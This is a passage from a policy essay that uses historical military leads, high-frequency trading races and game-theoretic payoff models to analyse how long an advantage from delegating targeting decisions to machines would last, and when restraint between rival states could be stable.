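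The theory's weak point is measuring how easily an organisation can change. When Horowitz applied it to terrorist groups that took up suicide bombing, he used a group's age as the estimate. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum where international relations scholars review each other's work, argued that a group's size would be a better guide. Horowitz warns of a similar problem with explanations based on military culture, since it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt something until it has tried. A government that wants to predict how long its lead will last needs to know what its rivals are able to adopt before they try.

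### Can a rival steal the know-how?

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that latecomers could catch up easily a century ago but no longer can, because weapons have become far more complex. Many scholars of international relations have assumed otherwise, reasoning that latecomers can copy what works and skip the mistakes. But a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with the others, so the number of things that can go wrong grows much faster than the number of parts.

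An imitator needs laboratories, test ranges and experienced engineers before it can use stolen plans. During the Cold War, Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning people have it from experience and cannot fully write it down. The United States lost some of this knowledge after it stopped making Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, and most of the people who knew how to make it retired or left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

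The brothers apply the same argument to software. In War on the Rocks, they write that even a fairly low rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code causes problems that take a long time to fix. At that rate, the F-35's code would contain about 33,000 defects. Someone who steals the code also gets the defects but not the engineers who know where to look for them.

Altmann and Sauer argued that autonomous weapons are easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require ores and centrifuges, which other governments can watch for and restrict, while autonomous weapons use sensors and computers that companies already make for civilian customers. The laser scanners in self-driving cars, for example, had fallen from five-figure prices to a few hundred dollars by 2017. The rest is software, which they described as "effortlessly copied". They thought that any country already developing armed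 drones could build autonomous weapons of some military use, and they counted ten such countries in 2016, up from two in 2001. They expected the leading countries to build better versions but doubted that this advantage would last.

The two arguments are mostly about different weapons. A stealth fighter needs a body that hides it from radar, an engine that few firms can build and software that controls everything from the radar to the pilot's oxygen, while a $150 guidance module for a small drone needs none of these. In an exchange over the brothers' article, Robert Farley objected that their theory fits the most advanced aircraft better than cruise and ballistic missiles, which have spread widely. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), where he made this objection, adds that governments sign treaties against proliferation because technical difficulty alone doesn't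 stop it.

Drones have since tested both views. In a 2019 interview (Gady, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*), Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away" because drones were hard to develop, needed communications networks that most countries lacked, and were vulnerable to basic countermeasures. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones. Gilli was thinking mainly of large drones like the Reaper, which the United States used for targeted killings, and he was right about countermeasures, as the jamming in Ukraine showed. But it would have been a serious mistake to conclude that drones would stay rare because the Reaper was hard to copy.

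How long a speed advantage lasts depends on what the first side has delegated to machines. Rivals could match cheap drones that recognise trucks within a year or two, and would spend most of that time setting up factories. A lead based on software that coordinates stealth aircraft, ships and satellites might last for decades. A first mover gains least from the cheap drones, because the lead is short and the ground troops they face can offset machine speed fairly easily.

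### Four famous leads

Some historical leads have reasonably clear dates. The lengths below run from first use or entry into service until the main rival could do roughly the same thing.

| Lead | Began | Rival matched it | Length | Decisive gains in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German poison gas | April 1915 | Britain, September 1915 | 5 months | None |
| HMS *Dreadnought* | December 1906 | Germany, 1909–1911 | 3–5 years | None |
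| US atomic bomb | August 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years | Possibly Japan's surrender |
| US precision strike | January 1991 | Russia, October 2015 | About 25 years | Kuwait in 1991, Baghdad in 2003 |

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. The defenders fled or choked, leaving a gap several kilometres wide, but German commanders had treated the attack as a trial and had too few reserves ready to advance through it. When they used gas again two days later, Canadian soldiers held on with wet cloths over their mouths, and the Allies were soon issuing simple masks. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, so Britain was able to use it at Loos that September. After that the Allies had an advantage in gas attacks, because the wind on the Western Front usually blew towards the Germans.

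Germany had poison gas but not yet the organisation to exploit it. It lost the advantage of surprise by first using the gas in an experiment, and soldiers then reduced much of the benefit by breathing through wet cloths, long before Britain had any gas. An army that first tries out delegated weapons on a small scale may also lose surprise, but if it waits until it has enough of them for a decisive attack, it will use them almost untested.

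HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship with turbines and a full set of heavy guns, had the firepower of two or three older battleships. German admirals had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept designing older types until late 1905, partly because the navy's chief feared he would lose political support if ships became more expensive. Gilli and Gilli find that Germany still copied the ship in three to five years and built better equipment in some areas. By their figures, 2.45% of British heavy shells and 2.3% of German ones hit at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

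Britain fought no naval war while it held the lead, so it never used the lead to win one. The new design also made Britain's own large fleet of older battleships obsolete. A state that already has the best military in the world should probably worry about this before it delegates targeting decisions to machines, because a new kind of fighting can let rivals compete from a more equal position.

Farley argued that *Dreadnought* was easy to copy because it mostly rearranged existing technology. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that many of the ship's parts were barely out of development. Warships had not used turbines until the late 1890s, for instance, and the Royal Navy did not settle on a system for aiming its guns until 1913. They compare Germany's success in copying *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth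 fighter. China still lagged after 20 years of work, despite extensive spying. That judgement dates from 2018, and China has since built its own stealth fighter in large numbers, so the gap may well be smaller now.

America's atomic monopoly lasted from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely based on the one dropped on Nagasaki. Spies inside the American project had supplied much of the design. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953, so it overestimated the American lead by almost four years. Historians still dispute how much the two bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, compared with the Soviet attack on Japanese forces that same week. The monopoly did not stop Moscow from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States had only about 50 bombs that year, and using them on a recent ally over Berlin would have been hard to justify.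 It kept a large lead in bombs and bombers for many years after the Soviet test, but by then any nuclear war risked an atomic attack in return.

Precision strike means hitting a particular building or vehicle from far away with guided weapons. Its usual starting date is 1991, because the United States combined guided weapons with stealth aircraft, satellites and detailed planning in that year's war against Iraq, though American aircraft had already dropped laser-guided bombs over Vietnam. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the munitions the United States used against Iraq. The bombing was followed by a ground war that took 100 hours. Russia showed a comparable ability in October 2015, when its ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria.

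This was by far the longest lead, and the only one that clearly helped to win wars. It depended on organisation as well as hardware, which fits the arguments of both Horowitz and the Gillis. But Soviet officers had understood the idea by the early 1980s, and their state collapsed in 1991, so the United States may have kept its lead for 25 years partly because its main rival disappeared. It also won those victories over Iraq, a much weaker country, and did not defeat the insurgents who came afterwards. Satellite navigation and cheap electronics eventually spread the ability far beyond the great powers. Russia's Shahed drones, for example, are an Iranian design.

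These four cases are famous because people remember dramatic weapons, so no one could calculate a typical lead from them. A fair sample would include innovations that failed, or that rivals saw and chose not to copy. The length of each lead also depends partly on which start and end dates are chosen. The precision-strike lead lasted more than 40 years if it began in Vietnam in 1972. The gas lead lasted a few weeks if it ended with the first masks. None of the four was a lead in decision speed itself.

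### The race between trading firms

Stock markets are a better place to study speed itself, because exchanges record events to the millisecond. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, examined two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over an hour or a minute, but not over a few milliseconds, because news of a change takes time to travel. When the Chicago price jumps, whoever reaches New York first can buy at the old price and make a nearly riskless profit, a practice called arbitrage.

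Trading firms spent heavily to trade faster than their rivals. In 2010 one company finished a new cable between Chicago and New York that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, at an estimated cost of $300 million. Within three years, microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete.

The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit on each unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points throughout. Competition made firms faster at capturing these profits without eliminating them. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility, averaging about a thousand a day. Together they were worth around $75 million a year, or roughly $300 each, before subtracting what firms spent on speed.

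The money comes from ordinary investors. Some firms constantly offer to buy and sell shares at posted prices. When news makes a firm's price out of date, the firm rushes to withdraw it while many others rush to trade on it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm usually loses to one of them, and it covers the loss by offering everyone slightly worse prices.

Budish and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma because in their model all the trading firms would be better off if they could commit not to invest in speed, but each has a reason to break such a commitment. They propose that the exchange collect orders and process them together at intervals, for example once a second. A firm that is one millisecond faster would then have an advantage only when news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, so its lead would be worth a thousandth as much.

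Trading firms kept competing on speed after the earlier study. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used London market records that include failed attempts to trade. Individual races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses, and the paper estimates that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's share markets.

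A blink takes about 400 milliseconds, so by 2005 every serious competitor in these trading races had handed the decision to a machine. Delegating gave no firm a permanent lead. Firms had to do it just to take part, and they began competing on cables and microwave towers instead. If war went the same way, the first military to delegate would gain an advantage for a while, then every military would pay for faster machines, and none could safely return the decision to humans.

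War would probably not go quite the same way. A trading firm that arrives a microsecond late gets nothing, but a missile fired a microsecond late does just as much damage. Trading is almost entirely computation and signals, while weapons also need time to fly to their targets. A fleet that fires slightly later than its enemy may therefore still fire in time, so flight time works a little like the proposed auctions.

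A trader also can't legally jam its competitors' cables or put out decoys. It competes a thousand times a day and soon finds out if it is too slow, while a military might fight one major war in a generation and has to guess. Because a slow military could lose its country rather than just some money, governments may pay for speed on much weaker evidence than traders would accept. Altmann and Sauer also point out that a stock exchange has an authority above it that can impose rules on everybody, which states do not. The prisoner's dilemma in trading comes partly from the rules of the exchange, which a regulator could change.

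### A model of an arms race

Wilmes and van Waas (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, used a computer model in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* to study what happens when one side insists on more human control. They based the model on earlier research and interviews with Dutch defence experts. The model follows two imaginary countries for 30 years. The leader starts with a bigger economy and more and better autonomous systems, but the challenger's economy grows faster. Each country watches the other's arsenal, misjudges it by up to about 25%, and buys more when it thinks it is too far behind or not far enough ahead.

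They ran the model 5,000 times with different combinations of assumptions, such as growth rates and purchasing delays. They counted a run as an arms race if either country's defence spending rose by more than 50% within five years. The winner was the country with the more effective arsenal at the end, measured as the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness.

About 40% of the runs became arms races, although the paper's abstract says that most did. The leader won only 26% of the races, compared with half of the runs that didn't become races. It tended to lose when it needed more people per system than the challenger, and it won only when it could buy new systems faster. A race was more likely when the challenger reacted quickly. The challenger also had an advantage because it bought mostly new equipment, while the leader still owned many old systems.

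Wilmes and van Waas then tested an agreement that limits both countries to systems that act only after a person approves. The agreement cut the share of runs with races from 40% to 29%, but the leader now won only 12% of them. Because the countries could no longer compete on autonomy, they competed on numbers, which favoured the challenger because it needed fewer operators.

That argument against such an agreement is weaker when all the runs are counted, not just the races. Without the agreement, the leader wins 26% of the races and 50% of the other runs, or about 40% of the total. With it, there are fewer races, and the leader wins 12% of them and 49% of the other runs, or about 38% of the total. In this model, the agreement prevents more than a quarter of the races and lowers the leader's overall chance of staying ahead by about two percentage points.

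The leader did far better by holding the challenger back, for example by restricting its access to computer chips or luring away its scientists. Races then fell to 10% of runs, and the leader won about 85% of all runs. But Wilmes and van Waas did not include the cost of such a campaign, its chance of failure, or the anger it might cause.

The model treats human control only as a staffing cost, with more operators per system and longer training for each. It doesn't simulate combat, so it cannot show whether slower decisions would lose a battle. A leading country that demands more human control falls behind because it can afford fewer weapons. The assumption that more control requires more staff is close to the truth if every drone needs its own pilot, but much less so if software flies the drones and people only approve the targets. A country that wants to keep humans in targeting decisions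 could therefore automate the flying first to reduce its risk of being overtaken.

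## When is this a prisoner's dilemma and when an assurance game?

The trading firms were in a prisoner's dilemma because each gained from more speed whatever the others did. Rival militaries are in the same position only if delegating pays both when the other side holds back and when it delegates. Whether it does depends on how a government ranks four outcomes. Game theorists give each one a letter:

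- T, the temptation, is a state's payoff if it delegates alone.
- R, the reward, is its payoff if both sides hold back.
- P, the punishment, is its payoff if both delegate.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what it gets if it holds back alone.

A payoff measures how much a government likes an outcome, all things considered. RAND, an American research organisation, first studied the prisoner's dilemma because of its implications for the nuclear arms race, according to E-IR, an international relations website. Ranking the same four payoffs in a different order produces a different game.

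| Game | Ordering | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Delegate | Delegate |
| Assurance game | R > T and P > S | Hold back | Delegate |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Delegate | Hold back |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Hold back | Hold back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Delegate | Delegate |

In harmony there is no problem to solve. Neither side has reason to seek an agreement in deadlock, because both prefer mutual delegation to mutual restraint. An observer who sees two states delegate can't tell from that alone whether they are in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game in which trust failed.

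*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains the assurance game with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who trap a stag together all eat well. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so none has a greedy reason to leave. But a hunter may leave because he thinks another has misunderstood the plan or can't resist rabbits, and if he voices this doubt, the others have more reason to leave too. Two states that both want mutual restraint can fail to achieve it in the same way.

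In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone would not stop either state from delegating, since each would do so even if it were certain that its rival would not. In chicken, each side wants to delegate and have the other back down, so it has reason to make its own choice look irreversible. For example, a government might announce that its drones no longer have a radio link through which anyone could stop them.

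### An illustration

The following model uses made-up numbers to show how the size and duration of a lead affect the game. It has five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that a state that delegates alone gets to use its lead before the rival offsets or copies it.
- *G* is what the leader gains if it uses the lead.
- *L* is what the laggard then loses.
- *c* is the cost of delegating, from errors such as friendly fire and from loss of control.
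- *x* is the extra cost to each side when both delegate, because their machines may react to each other in ways that nobody planned.

If mutual restraint counts as zero, the payoffs are:

*R = 0*

*T = qG − c*

*S = −qL*

*P = −(c + x)*

*P* does not include *G* or *L* because neither side has a lead when both delegate. A state gains by delegating alone if *qG* > *c*. It gains by delegating in response to its rival's delegation if *qL* > *c* + *x*.

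Suppose *c* is 3 and *x* is 2. The table compares a case where the leader's gain equals the laggard's loss with one where the loss is four times the gain.

| *q* | *G* = 20, *L* = 20 | *G* = 20, *L* = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0625 | Harmony | Harmony |
| 0.0625 to 0.15 | Harmony | Assurance game |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 0.25 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |

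With equal stakes (*L* = *G*), the game is never an assurance game, because a lead that is not worth having, given how unlikely it is to be useful, is also not worth fearing. An assurance game requires a lead that is not worth seeking but is still dangerous to face, which means *L*/*G* must exceed (*c* + *x*)/*c*, or 5/3 here. A shorter lead weakens the case for delegating, but it produces an assurance game only if falling behind hurts considerably more than leading helps.

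This is probably true of a state content with its borders. Jervis points out that a military advantage may bring no political gain, and that conquered land can be costly to garrison and hard to absorb. A defeated state can lose its independence. For a government that wants to conquer its neighbour, *G* may be at least as large as *L*.

How long a lead lasts affects *q* because the leader needs an occasion to use it. Suppose war is 5% likely in any year and the leader never starts one to exploit its lead. A two-year lead then gives a *q* of about 0.1, and a ten-year lead about 0.4. With equal stakes of 20, the game would be harmony for leads of up to about three years, chicken for leads of three to five and a half years, and a prisoner's dilemma for longer ones. These figures apply only in peacetime. Germany's five-month lead in poison gas would have been worth very little by this measure,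 but the war had already begun. In a crisis, *q* can rise sharply even if the weapons don't change.

### How much trust does restraint need?

Suppose *q* is 0.1, *G* is 20 and *L* is 80. The payoffs are then R = 0, T = −1, P = −5 and S = −8, so the states are in an assurance game. A state that holds back when its rival delegates gets −8 instead of −5, which is 3 less than if it had delegated too. A state that delegates when its rival holds back gets −1 instead of 0, so it loses only 1 by not holding back. Holding back therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the state is more than 75% confident that its rival will do the same.

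The required confidence rises steeply with *q*, from 50% at a *q* of 0.08 to 88% at 0.12 and 97% at 0.14. In the upper part of this range, mutual restraint is possible in theory, but a single ambiguous intelligence report could end it.

A state can reduce its need to trust a rival by making itself harder to hurt. Jervis argues that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before choosing. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb reasoned this way, because they thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. In the example, if dispersing ships and hardening bases cuts *L* from 80 to below 50, holding back is the state's best choice whatever its rival does.

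A state may even benefit from helping its rival become less vulnerable. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts thought both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. A rival with less to fear from a surprise has less reason to delegate as a precaution. But lower vulnerability doesn't always lead to restraint. With equal stakes of 20 and a *q* of 0.3, cutting *L* to 15 turns a prisoner's dilemma into chicken, in which each side still wants to delegate if the other doesn't.

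More accurate weapons can make restraint harder. Suppose engineers reduce the cost of errors, *c*, from 3 to 1. With *G* at 20, *L* at 80 and *q* at 0.1, a state that delegates alone now gains 1 instead of losing 1. This turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though no state's machines have become faster. A government that meets Kendall's condition, by making its AI better than a person at choosing targets, also removes one of its reasons to hold back.

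### Playing more than once

States face this choice repeatedly, as they buy and update weapons, so a state that delegates today may be worse off later. The prisoner's dilemma with equal stakes of 20 and a *q* of 0.5 has payoffs of T = 7, R = 0, P = −5 and S = −10. Under a policy called a grim trigger, each side holds back until the other delegates, and then delegates forever. A state that delegates first then gains 7 in that round and loses 5 in every later one.

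Restraint can survive if each government gives the next round enough weight compared with the present one. The minimum weight is (T − R)/(T − P), which is 7/12 here, or about 58%. The weight reflects both a government's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A president who expects to leave office within a year may give the next round less weight than the country's admirals do.

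The calculation assumes that the rival notices after one round. If it takes three rounds, the cheater collects the payoff of 7 three times before the punishment starts, and the minimum weight rises to about 84%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model of two AI firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes secret racing more attractive. For weapons the delay could be long, because delegation is hard to see from outside.

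Repetition helps much less if one victory ends the contest, because the loser can no longer punish anyone. At a *q* of 0.5, the cheater has an even chance of using its lead before the punishment begins. If using that lead brings final victory, the minimum weight on the future rises from 58% to about 74%. At a *q* of 0.9 it would be 97%, and if victory is certain, no amount of concern for the future is enough. The problem is clearest for fleets that can disable each other in a single salvo. Armies that scatter their troops and replace their drones every month are likely to survive a surprise attack and retaliate.

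Cooperation can also break down when both states know which round is the last. In that round neither fears later punishment, so both delegate. Since both expect this, delegating in the round before would not change what happens in the last one, so they delegate then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An arms agreement with a fixed expiry date could be vulnerable to this, though governments can renew it and usually care about their reputation in other dealings.

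Jervis recommends dividing one large transaction into many small ones, so that each side can check that the other has kept its word before it risks more. Two navies might first agree that humans will still decide whether to attack crewed aircraft, then extend the rule to ships a few years later. If every payoff is a tenth as large, the minimum weight on the future is still 7/12, but no single act of cheating is likely to win the whole contest.

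### What formal models of AI races add

Most formal work on AI races concerns general AI rather than weapons. Researchers using fairly similar mathematics have reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they disagree about how bad an accident would be and who would suffer the harm.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the case for an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma", in *The Manhattan Trap*. They discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Advocates of racing assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and reason that it makes racing dangerous even for the winner. A rival might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they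 kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions.

They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table, read in the usual way, gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back to do so itself, because racing alone yields 8 less than mutual restraint. The optimism therefore comes mostly from the size of that gap, whereas the argument for an assurance game requires only that states slightly prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

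Little of this carries over to delegated weapons. A military can't disarm a nuclear power by letting its drones choose their own targets, and losing control of an air defence battery would be a much smaller disaster. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman fear could benefit the authoritarian governments that worried Robert Work. Katzke and Futerman also expect inspection to be fairly easy because a superintelligence project would be distinct from civilian AI, but delegation would be much harder to inspect.

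*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), allows for both games. In its basic model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme, and exactly one reaches AGI first. The winner receives *A* and the loser *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a lower chance, *w*. If either country accelerates, both lose *D* because of the added danger.

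Accelerating alone adds (0.5 − *w*) × (*A* − *B*) to a country's expected payoff. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the shared cost, *D*, and an assurance game if it is less. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and the slower country has a 20% chance of winning. Accelerating alone then adds 24, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 20 and an assurance game if it is 30.

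Chicken and harmony cannot occur in this model, because once one country accelerates, both suffer the full loss *D*, and the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. This assumption might fit a dangerous AI that escapes and harms everyone, but it fits most weapon failures poorly. A state whose drones attack its own troops suffers most of that loss itself, and could have avoided it by holding back even if its rival had delegated. An accidental war would hurt both sides, but even a great danger gives a state no reason to hold back if holding back doesn't reduce it.

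Abraham and colleagues also assume that the harm from an accident doesn't depend on the size of the prize, which they list among their model's limitations. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the opposite assumption, that whatever makes superintelligence worth winning also makes it dangerous to build. Weapons probably fall somewhere in between. A commander who lets software direct a whole fleet stands to gain and lose more than one who lets it direct a single gun. But a navy can limit the damage from errors by restricting where and for how long the software may fire, and still keep much of the gain in missile defence.

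Abraham and colleagues then let the race run for many rounds, with some chance that nobody wins in a given round, so what countries earn in the meantime also matters. In the example with a shared cost of 20, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 4 if the race ends that round. If there is a 90% chance that it will not end, a country that would otherwise accelerate alone holds back as long as the normal programme yields at least 0.44 more than accelerating in each round without a winner. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 4. Something similar should hold for weapons. While war is unlikely, a military that holds back benefits from fewer accidents every year, and the lead it gives up may never matter.

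Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophic loss of control. By their formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty race if they think losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

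A smaller advantage for the winner therefore makes restraint easier, as a lower *q* does in the weapons model. But restraint in their model also requires that the catastrophe be at least roughly as bad as victory is good. Few failures of a conventional weapon would be that bad for a state fighting for survival. An accidental nuclear war would be, but nobody has good grounds for estimating a 15% risk that delegated weapons would cause one.

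Roussel and colleagues also find a case in which the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races. If the stronger state would win 88% of the time at equal effort, this is the only stable outcome when a catastrophe is about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The stronger state is likely to win without taking the risk, while the weaker one has little chance unless it races. This may apply fairly well to weapons, since a country with the best aircraft and pilots can keep people in charge of its aircraft and still be likely to win, whereas a country with worse ones may gamble on autonomy.

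In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any moment, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both grows as their AI gets further ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, pacing themselves is a stable outcome but racing all the time is not. In between, both patterns are stable, and which one the firms follow depends on their expectations. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they go only as fast as safety research allows. They are better off racing if the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%. Faster safety research helps restraint, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race that continues only because each firm expects the other to race. Two militaries could likewise keep delegating targeting decisions only because each expects the other to, even after their original reasons for delegating had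 disappeared.

An accumulating risk can also turn a deadlock into a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players get 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both play safe. But unsafe choices add to a player's risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe expect 59 each, while two who always play unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Once the risk of ruin passes about 13%, both would do better by playing safe, although the unsafe option still looks better in every round. A navy could similarly overlook the accumulated risk of its autonomous weapons if it reviews them one uneventful patrol at a time.

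At the pessimistic end, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma because states care more about relative capability than absolute safety. Its formula for a state's security is the state's own capability minus the rival's, multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. More capability raises this score whatever the rival does, so pausing alone lowers it. The formula has no term for accidents, so it describes a government that ignores them, and such a government will almost automatically race. Some defence ministries may well think like this, but showing that they do would require separate evidence.

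### Where two players and two choices are too few

The weapons model has only two states. Zagare, in *Multilateral Arms Races*, finds that adding even a third makes a prisoner's dilemma much harder to escape. The trust that an assurance game requires also becomes harder to achieve. Suppose a state needs 75% confidence that none of its rivals will delegate, and it is 90% sure of each one. If the rivals decide independently, its confidence that all of them will hold back is 81% with two rivals, which is enough, but only 73% with three. Zagare adds that pausing can still be rational if some states form a coalition that benefits from restraint whatever the others do. The largest military powers might be such a coalition if they fear each other much more than they fear anyone else.

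The model also assumes that both states have the same stakes. Suppose instead that a satisfied state has a *G* of 20 and an *L* of 80, while a rival that wants to conquer territory has a *G* of 80 and an *L* of 20. At a *q* of 0.1, the satisfied state wants to do whatever its rival does, but the rival wants to do the opposite of what the satisfied state does. The rival gains 5 by delegating alone, but it loses 5 if both delegate and only 2 if it alone holds back. No combination of choices is stable, because one of the two states would always do better by switching.

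In practice, neither government knows the other's payoffs. If a satisfied state sees a 30% chance that its rival is a would-be conqueror, it can be at most 70% confident that the rival will show restraint, which is less than the 75% it needs to hold back itself. It therefore delegates, even if the rival is just as satisfied. The rival may then take that delegation as evidence that the first state is a would-be conqueror.

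Governments may not consider all four outcomes. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built them, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never mentioned the outcome in which neither built. A defence ministry that leaves out mutual restraint in this way will favour delegating targeting decisions to machines under almost any set of payoffs.

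Analysts can also decide which game it is by how they describe the situation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, assigns prisoner's dilemma payoffs to a defence minister's choice between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly. The Centre for Land Warfare Studies (2026), an Indian army think tank, applies the prisoner's dilemma to a confrontation over such weapons between India and China. But its paper also describes benefits that India would enjoy whatever China did, such as constant surveillance of a long border and less strain on the soldiers who guard it. If these benefits outweighed the harm from errors and from the two sides' machines reacting to each other, India would prefer mutual delegation to mutual restraint. If the same were true for China, the game would be a deadlock, and neither country would gain from a treaty requiring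 restraint.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. It seeks better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. The objection is fair, since a matrix of four payoffs leaves out bargaining, inspections and allies. The weapons model is still useful for checking whether a claim is consistent. For example, someone who says that machine speed brings only a brief advantage, but also that rivals must follow, needs to explain why falling behind briefly would be so dangerous.

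A state can delegate some targeting decisions and not others. For example, a navy can delegate missile defence to machines but require a human decision for every attack on a crewed ship. Two rivals can therefore be in a deadlock over one weapon and an assurance game over another, and a single treaty on all autonomous weapons would have to cover both situations.

A state can also keep a tested automatic mode switched off, ready to follow its rival at short notice. In the assurance game with a *q* of 0.1, suppose this reserve halves the chance that a rival gets to use its lead. The state with the reserve then does best to hold back whatever its rival does, so it no longer needs to trust the rival. A rival without a reserve still needs to be 60% confident that the first state will hold back, down from 75%, even though that state is openly testing weapons that fire by themselves.

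## Does a short-lived lead make a crisis more dangerous?

A navy that has tested an automatic mode but keeps it switched off has less need to trust its rival in peacetime. In a confrontation, it can switch the mode on within hours, and so can any rival that has one. Governments therefore make two separate decisions about delegation. They decide over several years of peacetime whether to build and test weapons that can fire by themselves, and they decide during a crisis, perhaps in a single night, whether to switch those weapons on and whether to shoot first.

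Few governments would spend much on a lead that will probably be gone before the next war. But a government that already has the lead and expects a war this month may lose it by waiting to attack.

### How a crisis changes the payoffs

In the model from the previous section, *q* is the chance that the only state to delegate gets to use its lead before its rival catches up. Suppose a lead lasts six months. If war is 5% likely in any year, *q* is about 0.025, which is too low for either state to want to delegate. If the same two states, with the same weapons, both think war is 90% likely within a week, *q* is about 0.9.

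The table uses the earlier numbers for a state that fears losing more than it hopes to win. A side that uses a lead gains 20, and the other side loses 80. Errors carry a loss of 3, and mutual delegation adds a loss of 2 for each side.

| Outcome for one state | Peacetime, *q* = 0.1 | Crisis, *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| It delegates alone (T) | −1 | 15 |
| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both delegate (P) | −5 | −5 |
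| It holds back alone (S) | −8 | −72 |
| Game | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the crisis, each side does better by delegating, whatever its rival does. It gains 15 more by delegating than by holding back if the rival holds back, and 67 more if the rival delegates, so most of the pressure comes from fear of falling behind. With these numbers, the game changes at a *q* of 0.15, long before most people would call a war imminent.

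Precautions that work in peacetime also become much weaker. At a *q* of 0.1, a state that cuts its possible loss from 80 to below 50 can hold back no matter what its rival does. At 0.9, it would have to cut the loss below 5.6 to hold back safely while the rival delegates. Keeping an automatic mode in reserve might halve the rival's chance of using its lead, from 0.9 to 0.45, but the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

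The model treats the risk of war as fixed, but governments in a crisis can change it. A concession that makes war less likely also lowers *q*, and may do more good than preparing to fight at machine speed. Errors also do more harm on the brink of war, because a single mistaken shot might start it. If this raised the harm from errors from 3 to more than 18, neither state would gain by being the only one to delegate, even at a *q* of 0.9, and the two would be back in an assurance game.

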